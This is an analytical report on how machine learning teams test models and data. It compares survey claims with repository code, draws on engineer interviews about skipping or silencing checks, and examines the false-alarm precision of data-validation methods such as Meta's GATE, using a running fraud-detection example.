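Cannavale and colleagues treat metamorphic testing as the clearest example of a technique that researchers favour and practitioners neglect. But in their own data, the gap is much wider for data checks, which rank first in the survey and almost last in the code.

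### How much of the gap comes from counting

The 3.3% for metamorphic testing is a share of files, while the 75% is a share of people. If the fraud team had 30 test files and one contained a metamorphic test, everyone on the team could truthfully report using the technique, even though it appeared in only 3.3% of their files.

A fairer comparison would use the share of projects with at least one metamorphic test. Cannavale and colleagues don't give that figure, but it can't be higher than 46%. The 2,018 files come from 146 projects, and the share would be 46% if each of the 67 metamorphic files belonged to a different project. If each project with metamorphic files had five of them, the share would be about 9%.

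The search also missed some tests. The researchers checked a sample of 376 files by hand and found that 48 were machine learning tests. The points system kept 42 of these, and the language model classified 34 of those correctly, so the whole procedure found about 71% of the 48. If it missed metamorphic tests at the same rate, the true number would be about 95 files.

Labelling errors could add a few more, since the language model and the researchers agreed on only about half the sampled files. However, the researchers told the model to choose the most specific label that fitted, so a file with both a smoke test and a metamorphic test should count as metamorphic. This rule probably kept the rarer techniques from being undercounted.

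These problems could explain a large part of the gap for metamorphic testing. To match the survey's 75%, about 110 of the 146 projects would need such a test. That would take at least 43 more files with metamorphic tests, each in a different project, which is unlikely but possible.

The way tests were counted explains almost none of the gap between reported use and repository code for adversarial testing. To match the survey, 86 projects would need an adversarial test, but the search found only one file. Even with several labels per file and a much better search, the number would probably stay small.

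Differences between the two groups could account for more of the gap. The code comes only from public projects that train models, while the survey also included people who work with models but don't train them. Someone who types hostile prompts into a chatbot to see whether it misbehaves might reasonably call that adversarial testing, but would leave no test file. A company's security team might also run such tests as occasional experiments and keep the code private.

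The other likely cause is that some respondents overstated their use. Symbolic execution, which explores a program using symbols instead of actual values, appeared in no files, yet 45% of respondents reported using it about monthly or more often. Neuron coverage, which measures how many of a neural network's units a set of tests activates, also appeared in no files, yet 39% reported using it. Both are technical procedures that people are unlikely to carry out informally. Some respondents may have misunderstood the terms or assumed that a tool they use does something similar.

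The payment arrangement could encourage this, because people who passed the screening questionnaire could earn a second payment from the main survey. One screening question asked whether they knew the general concept of machine learning testing, and anyone who wanted the second payment could guess which answer would help them pass.

If roughly 40% of this panel will report regular use of almost any technique, the 59% reported for adversarial testing is much weaker evidence of actual use than it seems. This inference is rough, because some of those 40% may be reporting accurately. Even if respondents overstated their testing by a factor of two, as developers did in the editor recordings, halving 59% would still leave about 30%.

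### The 252 projects without test files

Cannavale and colleagues describe their work as an analysis of 398 projects, but the 2,018 files came from only 146 of them. They don't explain why the other 252 contributed none. Some may keep their tests in notebooks or in languages other than Python, some may have tests that scored too few points, and others may not test their models.

The search would have missed all the tests in some projects by chance, especially projects with only one or two tests. This is unlikely to have happened in 252 projects unless unusual file names or folders hid all of a project's tests at once.

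These projects probably do test their ordinary code. *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* (2024), an analysis of 300 Python deep-learning projects on GitHub, reports average test automation of 77.3%. The samples differ, but the contrast suggests that many projects have automated tests but don't test their models.

If so, the gap is wider than it appears from the published percentages. At most 37% of the 398 projects would have a smoke test for a model, compared with 84% of respondents who report smoke testing. The share of projects that could have a metamorphic test would fall from 46% to 17%. This may be the best evidence in the comparison that reported use exceeds actual use, but it depends on an unexplained discrepancy.

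### Why data checks are missing from the code

The gap for data checks has a more ordinary explanation, which is that files containing them can score too low to be included. Suppose the fraud team keeps a file called "test_schema.py" in its "tests" folder and uses PyTest to check the columns of a table. The file gets one point for its folder, one for its name and one for PyTest. It gets no more because it doesn't import a major machine learning library or contain a word such as "accuracy". Three points are too few, so the file is excluded before it reaches the language model.

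Most working data checks aren't in test files. The fraud team's schema check runs inside the nightly job, on that day's payments, and its code would normally be part of the pipeline. The survey's definition is also loose enough to include an analyst who plots a column and looks for gaps. So the 89% could be close to the truth even if fewer than 89% of respondents have an automatic data check.

Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) got a very different result by reading a few projects more closely. For *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, they analysed 1,588 test cases by hand from 11 popular projects, including a self-driving platform, a speech recogniser and an organiser for scanned documents, and found tests of input data in all 11.

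Many of these tests check how the code handles bad data. One passes text to a function that expects an image and checks that the function raises an error. The fraud team could write a similar test using a made-up payment with "Portugal" in the country column, to confirm that the schema check rejects it. Such a test is useful, but it doesn't check whether today's payments are sound.

### What eleven projects test, and at which stage

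Openja and colleagues sorted the test cases by stage of work and by the property each one checks. They identified 17 properties, but more than half the tests cover only the most common fifth. Correctness and consistency are the most commonly tested properties in every type of project. A consistency test might run the same prediction twice, or save and reload a model, and require the same result.

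Correctness and consistency tests both cluster around training. On average, 25.2% of a project's correctness tests concern training, 16.1% the preparation of model inputs, 13.6% evaluation and only 3.8% monitoring. The corresponding figures for consistency tests are 31.4%, 18.8%, 11.5% and 3.4%. A public repository usually has no live traffic to monitor, so we can infer little from the low monitoring figures about companies that run models as a service.

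The summary figures across all techniques are less reliable. Openja and colleagues report that training receives the most testing, at 20.4%, but this is an unweighted average over 15 techniques, so the rarest technique counts as much as the most common. Backtesting, which tries a trading strategy on past data, makes up only 0.24% of the tests but contributes more than three of the 11.3 percentage points for data collection.

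About 17% of the test cases allow a margin of error, and every project has at least one that does. A common form accepts a result $r$ when the expected value is $e$ if

$$|r - e| < a + b\,|e|$$

where $a$ is a fixed margin and $b$ is a margin in proportion to the expected value. If the fraud team expects a catch rate of 0.715 and sets $a = 0.001$ and $b = 0.01$, the test accepts anything between about 0.707 and 0.723. That would tolerate the chance variation between its training runs and still catch a fall to 0.700.

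Tests for bias and fairness are rare. They make up 6.3% of test cases in DeepChem and 5.9% in nanodet, an object detector for mobile devices, and less than 4% in every other project. These figures are too high as a measure of subgroup checks, because Openja and colleagues also count tests for overfitting and underfitting as bias tests. They report that overfitting and underfitting tests were especially frequent in DeepChem.

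Only three projects had regression tests, which made up an average of 1.43% of their test cases. Regression tests also ranked low in the 2020 survey across companies. One of the three projects, the artificial intelligence platform NuPIC, runs a set of standard experiments after every change and fails the change if prediction accuracy drops below a limit. This check is the nearest equivalent to the fraud team's rule that a worse model must not replace the current one.

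Eleven projects are too few to show how common any kind of test is, and these are unusually popular ones. Openja and colleagues started with 29,972 repositories and kept the 500 with the most stars before filtering further. Their study is better evidence of what tests look like, because people read each test in context and could give it several labels.

### Why people avoid specialised tools

Cannavale and colleagues also asked respondents who rarely or never use specialised testing tools to explain why. They could tick more than one reason:

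- 40% preferred custom checks with tools they already use;
- 36% said the tools fit poorly with their programming language, framework or infrastructure;
- 34% lacked organisational support;
- 30% knew of the tools but found the effort or cost of integration too high;
- 18% didn't know of any suitable tools.

The preference for custom checks matches the code, where developers use general libraries even for metamorphic tests. One respondent's team writes its own tools "to avoid uncontrollable dependencies". A testing tool could also fit poorly with the fraud team's systems. If the team's nightly job runs in Java and the tool needs Python, someone has to export the payments, run the tool separately and send the result back before the new model goes live, so writing ten lines of Java may be quicker.

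Cannavale and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that practitioners avoid specialised tools deliberately, not because they are unaware of them. Only 33% of respondents had heard of Giskard, and only 29% had heard of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library for adversarial tests. People can't judge how much work it would take to integrate a tool they have never heard of. Many may have ticked "custom checks" because they use them, without having compared them with alternatives.

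Respondents also rated statements about the general difficulty of testing, which the researchers took from earlier academic work. The most popular, with 78% agreement, was that exhaustive testing takes too much computing power. 77% agreed that clear test oracles are lacking, and 59% saw random variation in model behaviour as a challenge. Exhaustive testing of anything takes a lot of resources, so agreement with the first statement is unsurprising and doesn't explain why a team would skip a one-minute smoke test.

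In the written answers, one person said it was hard to explain to product owners and other developers that tests of a model are less predictable than the developers' own tests. Another mentioned pressure from stakeholders who expect a clear pass or fail. The fraud team would face the same problem whenever a small fall in its catch rate might be due to chance.

All these answers are about why people don't adopt a tool or why testing is hard. False alarms were not among the listed reasons, and no question covered checks that a team had used and later switched off.

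## Interviews on why engineers add, skip or silence checks

Engineers have described in interviews what happens to checks after a team adopts them. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 machine learning engineers during the 2021–2022 academic year. Shankar and colleagues published a second account in 2024 with new labels for the participants. The participant lists match row by row in job, company size and field, and many quotations are identical. The two papers therefore describe the same 18 interviews, so this report counts each engineer once.

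The researchers first recruited participants through their professional contacts, who skewed towards large companies and the western United States. In later rounds, they recruited through online communities to reach people at smaller companies. Each interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes.

One detailed interview can show that a reason for skipping a check exists and how it works, but 18 interviews are too few to show how common that reason is. Five of the 18 engineers said that staff turnover undermines data checks. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the true share could be between about 10% and 53%. The questions were open-ended, so the other 13 may also have had the problem but talked about something else.

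Interviews can miss rare reasons. If a reason applies to one engineer in ten, there is a 15% chance that it applies to none of 18 engineers picked at random. Shankar and colleagues stopped recruiting when new interviews no longer produced new themes, so they had probably heard most of what engineers like these bring up. But the interviews don't measure how often each problem occurs.

### How a model reaches its users

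Ten of the engineers described releasing models in stages. One, at a cloud computing company, puts a new model on test machines, then on two successive groups of live machines, and finally releases it to everyone. Retraining was automatic, but engineers looked at the results themselves and decided whether a model should move to the next stage. Shankar and colleagues had expected companies to automate this process.

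An engineer who worked on a customer-support chatbot said the team first tested it in a sandbox, a separate copy with no real customers, by pretending to be customers and typing offensive messages. The team then gave the chatbot a very small share of real traffic and slowly increased the share. When a product manager noticed a strange reply, the team discussed whether to write a rule against it.

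Ten engineers also said that their teams add test cases after failures. At a small language-technology company, every failed prediction goes into a queue. Three people review it weekly, analysts collect similar examples, and the team adds these to the data it uses to test later models. The fraud team could do the same with the petrol station thefts it missed. Adding cases after failures keeps the tests close to real problems, but each new kind of failure has to affect some customers first. A manager at a bank said that teams can find some failures earlier if they sort test cases by the size of the model's error and build a separate test set for each weak group.

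A shared test set is of limited use if each engineer uses it differently. Shankar et al. report that seven engineers recalled bugs caused by colleagues evaluating models in different ways. At a retail company, everyone working on one model had a slightly different copy of the evaluation code. Copying the code was quicker because reviews of changes to the shared version couldn't keep up with the new tests. Everyone working on the model could still truthfully have said in a survey that they test on held-out data.

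### Rules that guard the output

When a model makes a mistake in live use, engineers often add a simple rule instead of retraining it. The language-technology company's model kept failing to recognise the Egyptian president's name, which people spell in many ways. Retraining would have meant relabelling all the training data, so the engineer wrote a rule that looks for similar spellings. The chatbot team blocks any suggested reply that contains a time of day, because the model invents opening hours.

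These rules accumulate partly because engineers hesitate to remove them. One engineer, who worked on recommendations, told Shankar and colleagues that removing old rules was too risky even after the model had improved, since other parts of the system might depend on them. Their paper names no other interviewee for this claim, but it plausibly explains why some checks remain after they are no longer needed. Teams may also keep rules that block bad replies while neglecting data alerts because someone has to read an alert every time it fires, while the rules run without anyone's attention.

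### When engineers ignore alerts

Nine engineers worked with alerts on individual input columns and predictions. Even if each alert is reasonable by itself, the false alarms add up. Suppose a team has $n$ independent checks, and each raises a false alarm on a fraction $p$ of days. The chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If the fraud team checks 200 columns and each check gives a false alarm on 1% of days, the engineer on call gets at least one on 87% of days.

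The most detailed account of ignoring alerts comes from one person, the engineer who worked on recommendations. That engineer ignored most alerts, estimated that 90% didn't need immediate action, and could remember only one in years that had been worth getting up for at night. Alerts in that 90% could still be correct. For example, an alert about a column that is slowly losing values could wait until next week.

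A manager at an advertising company described a tool that shows the engineer on call how often colleagues have ignored a given alert. The manager gave the example of an alert that had fired 1,000 times and been ignored 45% of the time, but this figure was an illustration and not a measured rate for the company.

There is less evidence that engineers switch alerts off. Shankar and colleagues write that too many false alarms led to fatigue and to silencing alerts, and the 2024 paper lists muting alerts as a bad habit, but neither paper identifies an interviewee who did it. The later paper adds that experienced engineers prefer to read the alerts and filter them mentally. If they know the system's usual patterns, they can learn something about its state even from a false alarm.

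New colleagues don't know those patterns. At the advertising company, they panicked during their first shifts, so the team had them follow an experienced engineer until they learned which alerts mattered. This works as long as the experienced engineers stay. A cybersecurity company was trying a more lasting solution by rewriting its alerts to fire only for events the team wanted to fix.

Some engineers keep checks that they don't expect to prevent problems. An engineer at a small finance company said monitoring was sometimes useful for self-protection. If someone asked why a model had got worse, the engineer could point to a shift in customers' behaviour, but probably couldn't have stopped the decline. Only this engineer and the one at the cybersecurity company are identified as saying that commercial monitoring services had failed to prevent problems.

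### Checks that appear when a prototype goes live

The engineers in those interviews already had models in production. In *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier step, turning a prototype into a working product. They interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe about it between December 2024 and March 2025. The participants had a median of four years' experience, and about a third were researchers.

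Practitioners usually build a prototype in a notebook, a document that combines code with its results and runs one piece at a time. After each piece, they look at a table or chart and decide whether to continue. Once the code runs by itself every night, nobody makes these checks. Shome and colleagues call the missing safeguards "oversight debt", because somebody has to build automatic replacements before the product can run safely. On this view, a notebook without tests isn't necessarily careless, since its author was checking the results by eye.

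Three interviewees described the first replacement, data assertions, which are schema and range checks written as short tests. One interviewee, whose company sells flights, hotels and car rentals, keeps the code for each business separate. After adding an input to one business's code, the team can test that the number of inputs has gone up by exactly one.

Two interviewees test small pieces of code with mock data, invented rows that imitate real ones. The fraud team could test its currency conversion this way. Shome and colleagues report that practitioners find it hard to test a model with mock data because the invented rows lack the scale and statistical patterns of real data.

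Two others test a model on samples that shift from week to week, to imitate the drift they have seen in live data. One begins with a few popular regions, then moves to a whole country and eventually a continent. The fraud team could train a model on payments from January and test it separately on each week of February and March. If the catch rate falls steadily, the team can estimate roughly how long the model will last. The test can only reproduce changes that already appear somewhere in the data.

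Only one interviewee described a check designed to halt the pipeline. When the data fail a quality test, the job stops and the figures don't reach the company's reports until someone fixes the problem. The interviewee preferred a missing figure to a wrong one because people base business decisions on the reports.

Engineers may also add a check to save money. Another interviewee checks the date ranges and available columns before starting a training job, to avoid paying for computing time on a run that is bound to fail. The engineer who writes this check benefits from it the same day, unlike one who writes a check for drift that might appear next year.

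Shome and colleagues point out that building all this early makes sense only if the prototype is likely to reach users. The advertising manager in the earlier interviews estimated that about 40% or 50% of the team's ideas reached a first launch, and that the team then dropped about half of those. Only 20% to 25% survived, so most thorough checks written at the start would have been wasted.

Privacy rules can make some checks impossible. One interviewee who handles sensitive client data is not allowed to store any of it, so the team cannot compare today's inputs and predictions with last month's. It has to rely on weaker signs of trouble, such as user complaints.

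### Why engineers trust live tests most

Shome and colleagues report that practitioners consistently see no substitute for testing a model in production, although they cite only one interviewee, who works at the travel company. That company runs A/B tests, which give the old and new models to different groups of users and compare the results. It also uses interleaving, which mixes two models' suggestions in one list and records which ones people choose. Only live tests combine real user behaviour, the full volume of data and whatever is unusual about the current week.

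The cloud computing engineer had told Shankar and colleagues much the same a few years earlier, in the remark that gave their 2024 paper its title. The ten engineers with staged releases also acted as if they believed it. This view makes sense for products whose users react to the output. A shadow deployment can't show whether people would click on a new model's recommendations, because users never see them.

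Teams that rely on live tests have a reason to neglect earlier ones. If the fraud team will try a new model on 1% of payments anyway, a mediocre offline test may seem to add little. But a live test can only detect what it measures. An A/B test that compares total fraud losses could miss the collapse in the catch rate for Portuguese cards, which a subgroup check would have found before release. Live tests are also slow, so many engineers wanted to discard weak ideas earlier. The advertising manager said that trying a new input took more than three months.

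### Which qualities engineers care about

Engineers may also skip a check because they don't think the quality it measures matters for their product. In *Quality Assurance for Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 15 practitioners in Singapore, China, Canada and the United States to rate 11 qualities of an AI system from 1 (not important) to 5 (critically important). The table gives the results for six of these qualities, with the main problems and remedies raised in the interviews. The published counts add up to 14 people, not 15.

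| Quality | Rated 4 or 5 | Main challenges | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 14 of 14 | Too few examples of rare cases; missing ground truth | Live audits, rebalanced data and fixed rules; human review and learning from feedback |
| Relevance (the model suits the data it will meet) | 11 of 14 | Limits of learning from data alone; a training goal that differs from the business goal | Fixed rules; knowledge of the field |
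| Efficiency | 10 of 14 | Trade-offs between speed, cost and accuracy | Smaller models and more efficient pipelines |
| Deployability (the model fits into existing systems) | 8 of 14 | Differences between computing environments | Custom adjustments and deployment platforms |
| Robustness (performance holds up when data change) | 6 of 14 | Too few examples of rare cases | Regular data collection and retraining; better algorithms |
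| Interpretability (people can see how the model works) | 6 of 14 | Choosing a method of explanation; complex models are harder to explain | Simple models only |

Most of the remedies change the model or its data, and only a few, such as live audits, test anything. A team that retrains every week to keep up with drift may feel it has dealt with robustness without ever measuring how fast its model gets worse. Seven engineers told Shankar and colleagues that frequent retraining handled gradual drift. Another engineer, whose company retrained daily, said the team had never had to deal with an outdated model.

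Interviewees rated fairness as least important. Wang and colleagues report a median of 0 for it on a scale that starts at 1, so their printed medians seem to be one point too low. A corrected median of 1 would mean that at least half the interviewees considered fairness unimportant for their work. It mattered mainly to companies that feed demographic data into their models. Looking only at demographic inputs misses indirect effects. For example, the fraud model has no column for ethnicity, but it could still block more genuine payments from one community because of where its members shop. Shankar and colleagues didn't ask their engineers about fairness, so their interviews provide no evidence for or against this result.

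Ratings for robustness depended on how fast the data change. An interviewee who looks for security flaws in Python code rated robustness 5, because the flaws of 2023 differed noticeably from those of 2022. Another, who collects information from a fixed set of websites with a stable format, rated it 1. Skipping a drift check seems reasonable in the second case, at least until a website changes its design.

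Giving robustness a low rating is less clearly reasonable for fraud detection. An interviewee in financial risk control said that fraud methods constantly evolve and that the best model changes with them. Yet the same person rated robustness only 3, and Wang and colleagues describe the field's data as stable. The interviewee may have been thinking of the data's format when rating robustness and of criminals' behavior when discussing models. An engineer on the fraud team could make the same mistake and skip a drift check because the table looks the same every month.

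Wang and colleagues also drew 21 good practices from their interviews and asked 50 other practitioners how much they agreed with each. Ten practices averaged above 4 out of 5, and another eight averaged above 3.5. The respondents were the researchers' professional contacts and people those contacts had invited. They rated their agreement with the practices, so the survey doesn't show how many people follow them.

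### Speed, ownership and reward

Speed is the clearest of several reasons for skipping checks that have little to do with false alarms, upkeep or missing labels. A manager at an autonomous-vehicle company told Shankar and colleagues that the most important measure of performance was the rate of experimentation. The cloud computing engineer used to hear complaints that model developers ignore good engineering practice, but had come to believe that they weren't lazy and that such practices were "contradictory to the agility of analysis and exploration". Shankar and colleagues cite three interviewees for this conflict between speed and good engineering practice.

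The engineers in one ads team reviewed each other's code changes, but their manager thought it wasn't worth the effort because reviewers found only minor errors. At the autonomous-vehicle company, however, a reviewer noticed that a large change to the training code had flipped the correct answers in some of the data. The flaw would have reduced accuracy only slightly, and the manager there couldn't think of a test that would have caught it. Both managers may be right about their own experience, because reviews that only rarely prevent a lasting fault will seem useless to most of the people who take part.

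A check also needs someone who is responsible for it. Six engineers described on-call rotations, in which one person handles all alerts for a week or two. A rotation determines who answers an alert, but not who decides whether the limit that triggers it still makes sense. If the engineer who set the limits has left, a successor may not know why an alert is triggered when 2% of account age values are missing rather than 5%. One interviewee worked with old, poorly documented models and didn't have strong expectations of what they should do. Setting limits for such models is hard because nobody knows what normal performance looks like.

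It can also be unclear which team is responsible for catching problems. One practitioner interviewed by Shome and colleagues recalled that developers had deliberately not told the operations team about certain decisions, to save time on coordination. Someone then changed a database query, which didn't stop the pipeline but could have caused nearly millions of euros in damage. The company added automatic alerts afterwards. The story comes from one person, but several Google teams similarly said in 2017 that they assumed the people supplying their data would notice any problem.

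The evidence that companies fail to reward testing is indirect, since neither account of the 18 interviews quotes anyone who says so. Eight engineers did say that their teams judge a model by business measures such as clicks or subscriptions, and one said that engineers must use such measures to convince the product team of every change. An engineer who adds an input that raises subscriptions by 1% can show the gain, but preventing a 1% fall with a check produces no visible change. An engineer choosing between the two therefore has a good reason to work on the input.

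Some companies get around this by creating separate teams to maintain the tests, so that model developers can move fast while others look for where the models fail. Shankar and colleagues report this practice in the field where the manager who measured the rate of experimentation worked.

### When skipping a check makes sense

Several engineers accepted that some faults would reach users. One told Shankar and colleagues that this was fine as long as the bugs weren't catastrophic. The engineer whose company retrained daily said that training jobs sometimes went wrong, but that the team could always go back to another model. Five interviewees kept an older or simpler model ready as a fallback.

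Their position can be put as a comparison of costs. Let $p$ be the chance that a release has a fault the check would catch, $h$ the harm the fault does per day, and $d$ the number of days until the team notices it and restores the old model. If the check costs $c$ per release, skipping it is cheaper on average when

$$c > p\,h\,d$$

Suppose a faulty fraud model would cost the company 20,000 euros a day if it handled every payment. The team starts it on only 1% of payments, which limits the loss to 200 euros a day. If 2% of releases have such a fault and the team notices within two days, the expected loss is at most $0.02 \times 200 \times 2 = 8$ euros per release. Paying an engineer to spend half an hour checking each release costs more.

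The result changes if the team notices a fault late. With a full release and a 14-day delay, the expected loss is 5,600 euros. Being able to reverse a release in five minutes helps little if nobody knows something is wrong, and many machine learning faults give no obvious sign. The flipped answers in the autonomous-vehicle company's training data could have gone unnoticed for as long as the model was in use. A team that wants to skip checks before release therefore needs good monitoring afterwards.

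For some harms, even immediate detection is too late. If a self-driving car hits someone, going back to the old model can prevent another accident but can't undo the first. Releasing the new model to only 1% of cars would make an accident less likely but no less serious. The autonomous-vehicle manager said that a good average score wasn't enough, because "you can't hit pedestrians". The company chose specific situations, such as cyclists and roundabouts, and tested its models on each.

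Decisions based on a model's output can be just as hard to undo. At the start of the Covid pandemic, the cloud computing company used fixed rules to reserve capacity for hospitals instead of relying on the model that allocated it to everyone else. The practitioner who halts the pipeline when data are bad also protects decisions, because correcting a report later doesn't reverse what a manager has already done with it.

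The same fraud team could reasonably skip an expensive test of the overall catch rate during a 1% trial and still insist on checking how many genuine payments the model would block. Missing a few more small thefts costs money, which the company can bear for a day or two. Blocking a traveller's only card can leave that person without a hotel room for the night, and restoring the old model the next morning won't help. An engineer at a second autonomous-vehicle company described a stricter policy, under which every change waits in a queue for a full evaluation. This slowed the team down, but the engineer thought it was worth it: "We'd much rather gate deploying a model than deploy a model that's bad."

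## False alarms measured in deployed data checks

A check that can block a release is only worth obeying if its warnings are usually right. How often they are right depends on the share of runs with a real fault, $p$, the share of those faults that the check catches, $s$, and the share of sound runs on which it gives a false alarm, $f$. Out of all runs, a fraction $ps$ have a fault and a warning, and a fraction $(1-p)f$ have a warning but no fault. Alert precision is therefore

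$$\text{precision} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose the fraud team's data have a fault on 0.5% of nights, and a check catches 90% of the faults and gives a false alarm on 2% of sound nights. Over 10,000 nights there are 50 faults, of which the check catches 45. On the other 9,950 nights it gives 199 false alarms. Only 45 of its 244 alarms are correct, a precision of about 18%, even though it is right on 98% of sound nights.

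The precision is low mainly because faults are rare. If 20% of nights had a fault, the same check would have 92% precision. Precision measured in a trial with many planted faults can therefore be far higher than the check would achieve in a pipeline that seldom breaks.

A single check with 18% precision would add little work, since it would give about nine warnings a year, of which one or two would be real. Running many checks adds much more. By the formula used earlier for the fraud team's 200 columns, 100 independent checks that each have a 1% false-alarm rate would raise at least one false alarm on $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, of nights without a fault. If faults still occur on 0.5% of nights, fewer than one in 100 nights with a warning would have a real fault, even if the checks catch every fault.

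Columns in a real table are rarely independent. If all 100 checks always fired together, false alarms would occur on only 1% of sound nights, but the engineer would get 100 warnings at once. If the checks formed ten independent groups of ten that fired together, false alarms would occur on 9.6% of sound nights, at least ten at a time. The average is one false warning per sound night in all these cases, so correlation changes only how the false warnings are grouped. Correlated checks also protect less than their number suggests, because ten checks that always fire together detect no more than one.

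### Schema checks and the edits that quiet them

False alarms from schema checks come mostly from legitimate changes in the data. At Google, software drafts the schema and engineers edit it. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* describes Google's schemas as type checks with loose bounds, such as a rule that ages can't be negative. Loose bounds seldom cause false alarms, but lists of allowed values cause more. If the fraud team drafted its schema from a month without any Maltese payments, the next Maltese payment would fail the check. An engineer would then add "MT" to the list, which would prevent the same false alarm from happening again.

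A drift check, by contrast, can fire again every Black Friday. But a list of allowed values also needs constant edits for some text columns, such as a column of shop names that gets new values every day. *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) reports that Google's and Amazon's approaches had high false-alarm rates on text columns in production data and often needed human intervention. The paper proposes a competing method, so Song had an interest in finding such problems. That method infers a pattern instead of a list. For the fraud team's country column, the pattern might be two capital letters, which would accept "MT" without an edit but would also accept "ZZ", which is not a country's code.

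According to *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Google's system checks several petabytes of data a day. The logs of such a system can show how often each kind of warning fires and whether it stops. A warning may stop because someone repaired the data, because someone edited the schema, or because the odd value did not come back. Only a repair is good evidence of a real fault, so the share of warnings that stop is not the same as alert precision.

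### Why checks on many columns over-alert

The engineers interviewed about alert fatigue seldom described switching off a check themselves, but there is a documented case at Meta. The company encouraged engineers to set alerts on completeness, the share of a column's values that aren't empty. If a column's completeness fell by more than 30%, the engineer on call was notified. There were so many false alarms that engineers silenced the alerts. Some got better precision by adjusting the limit by hand, but this took so much work that engineers eventually abandoned the method. Shankar and colleagues collected these experiences in informal interviews and don't say how many engineers were involved.

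Part of the problem was the number of columns. A model at Meta can have tens of thousands of input columns, and bugs elsewhere in the company almost always corrupt some of them. Many columns are also nearly identical, such as those recording whether someone watched a video for one second, two seconds or five. One bug can therefore set off many alerts but may barely affect the model, because other columns carry similar information.

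Regular patterns over time, such as weekly cycles, also cause false alarms. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) explain in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, the conference version of the same study, that many methods compare today's data with only one other batch, such as yesterday's data or all past data combined. These methods can flag Saturday's data because it differs from Friday's, even though it resembles data from other Saturdays.

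Very large tables also make statistical tests too sensitive. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common drift check, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With a million rows on each side, a gap of about 0.2 percentage points triggers a warning at the usual 5% significance level. The difference is real but probably too small to affect a model. Shankar and colleagues found that this test gave many false alarms and had better results with the Wasserstein distance, which adds up the differences across the whole distribution.

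Small batches cause the opposite problem, because chance alone can produce a large difference. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a table of census data in which nothing changed. One of the checks used the population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring. It divides a column's past values into bins and compares each bin's past share $e_i$ with today's share $a_i$:

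$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

With ten equal bins and 50 rows a day, each bin should hold about five rows. If by chance four bins hold eight rows and six hold three, the index is about 0.23, above the usual limit of 0.2. In the simulation, this check gave a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 rows, on an average of 12.2 days with 150 rows and 1.6 days with 200. A team could avoid most of these false alarms by waiting until it had enough rows.

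Singh also claims that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when many are run, greatly reduces false alarms, but the paper's tables show identical counts with and without it. The uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave at most 0.4 false-alarm days out of 30, although a single test at the 5% level should give about 1.5. The results for that test are therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a team should expect.

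### How Meta's method summarises a day

GATE, the method Shankar and colleagues developed, first summarizes each column of each day's data with six statistics: completeness, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of different values, the share taken by the most common value, and the Wasserstein distance from the previous day. It then compares these summaries, which takes much less computation than comparing petabytes of raw data.

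It converts each statistic into a z-score, the number of standard deviations between today's value and the average of the past seven days. This puts payment amounts and account ages on the same scale. It also prevents repeated alarms about columns that naturally grow, such as a video's total views.

Next, GATE uses about a month of past summaries to group columns that tend to move together. It averages the sizes of the z-scores within each group, which reduces each day to six numbers per group. GATE then measures the average distance between today's numbers and those of the most similar earlier days, leaving out days known to be bad. If that distance is unusually large, it raises one alert for the whole day. An ordinary Saturday should pass because its numbers are close to those of other Saturdays.

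An engineer can then see which groups, and which columns within them, were furthest from normal. In one case, a model had performed badly for several days and nobody had found the cause. Most of its more than 10,000 inputs had at least one unusual statistic. The most unusual group contained many columns related to audio, which pointed the engineers to a bug affecting sound.

Meta can leave out known bad days more easily than the fraud team could, because it learns quickly whether people clicked on a recommendation, while reports of fraud can take weeks. Until those reports arrive, the fraud team could treat a bad day as normal and compare later days against it, which could make a second bad day look acceptable.

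### The precision and recall that Meta measured

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram datasets from the summer of 2022, each covering about 30 days and at least 20,000 columns. The models predicted whether someone would click on recommended media. A day counted as bad if any of three measures worsened by more than a set amount: the model's error, the match between its predicted probabilities and actual behaviour, or clicks. An engineer confirmed that the bad days were real performance problems. Across three levels of severity, 17% to 33% of days were bad in the first dataset and 44% to 59% in the second.

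Shankar and colleagues compared the methods' precision with recall, the share of bad days caught, fixed at 90%. The best method had 2.9 times the precision of an earlier method in the first dataset and 1.3 times in the second, for an average of 2.1. The earlier method also compared daily summaries but didn't group columns. The researchers state these results only as ratios and show the precision itself in a bar chart.

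These results depend on very few bad days. At the strictest level, the first dataset had about five, and a method has to catch all five to reach 90% recall. If one looked almost normal, the alert threshold would have to drop far enough to catch it, which could add many false alarms. The researchers also used the known outcomes to find the threshold for 90% recall, whereas an engineer has to set it in advance.

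The first dataset failed about as seldom as most pipelines Shankar and colleagues had seen, but the second had unusually many bad days. The second dataset's precision figures therefore wouldn't apply to most pipelines, and neither dataset's figures would apply to one that breaks as rarely as the fraud team's. The table shows this by applying the formula to several checks at different fault rates. Two rows use error rates from *Rapid data quality investigations of gravitational-wave events* (2026), which tested software that looks for faulty detector data around possible gravitational-wave signals. At its usual threshold, the software flagged 96% of real data problems and gave false alarms in 24% of sound cases. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 10% reduced the share of problems it caught to just under 75%.

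| Check | Precision if 0.5% of runs are faulty | If 17% are faulty | If 59% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud example (catches 90%, false alarms 2%) | 18% | 90% | 98% |
| Gravitational-wave software, usual threshold | 2% | 45% | 85% |
| The same software, stricter threshold | 4% | 61% | 92% |
| A warning on every run | 0.5% | 17% | 59% |

On Meta's second dataset, a system that warned every day would have had a precision of up to 59%. This left little room for improvement, which may be why GATE's advantage was smaller there. Frequent failures also make a bad day less unusual, and so harder to detect as an anomaly. Averaged over many thresholds, the earlier method's precision was slightly higher than GATE's on this dataset.

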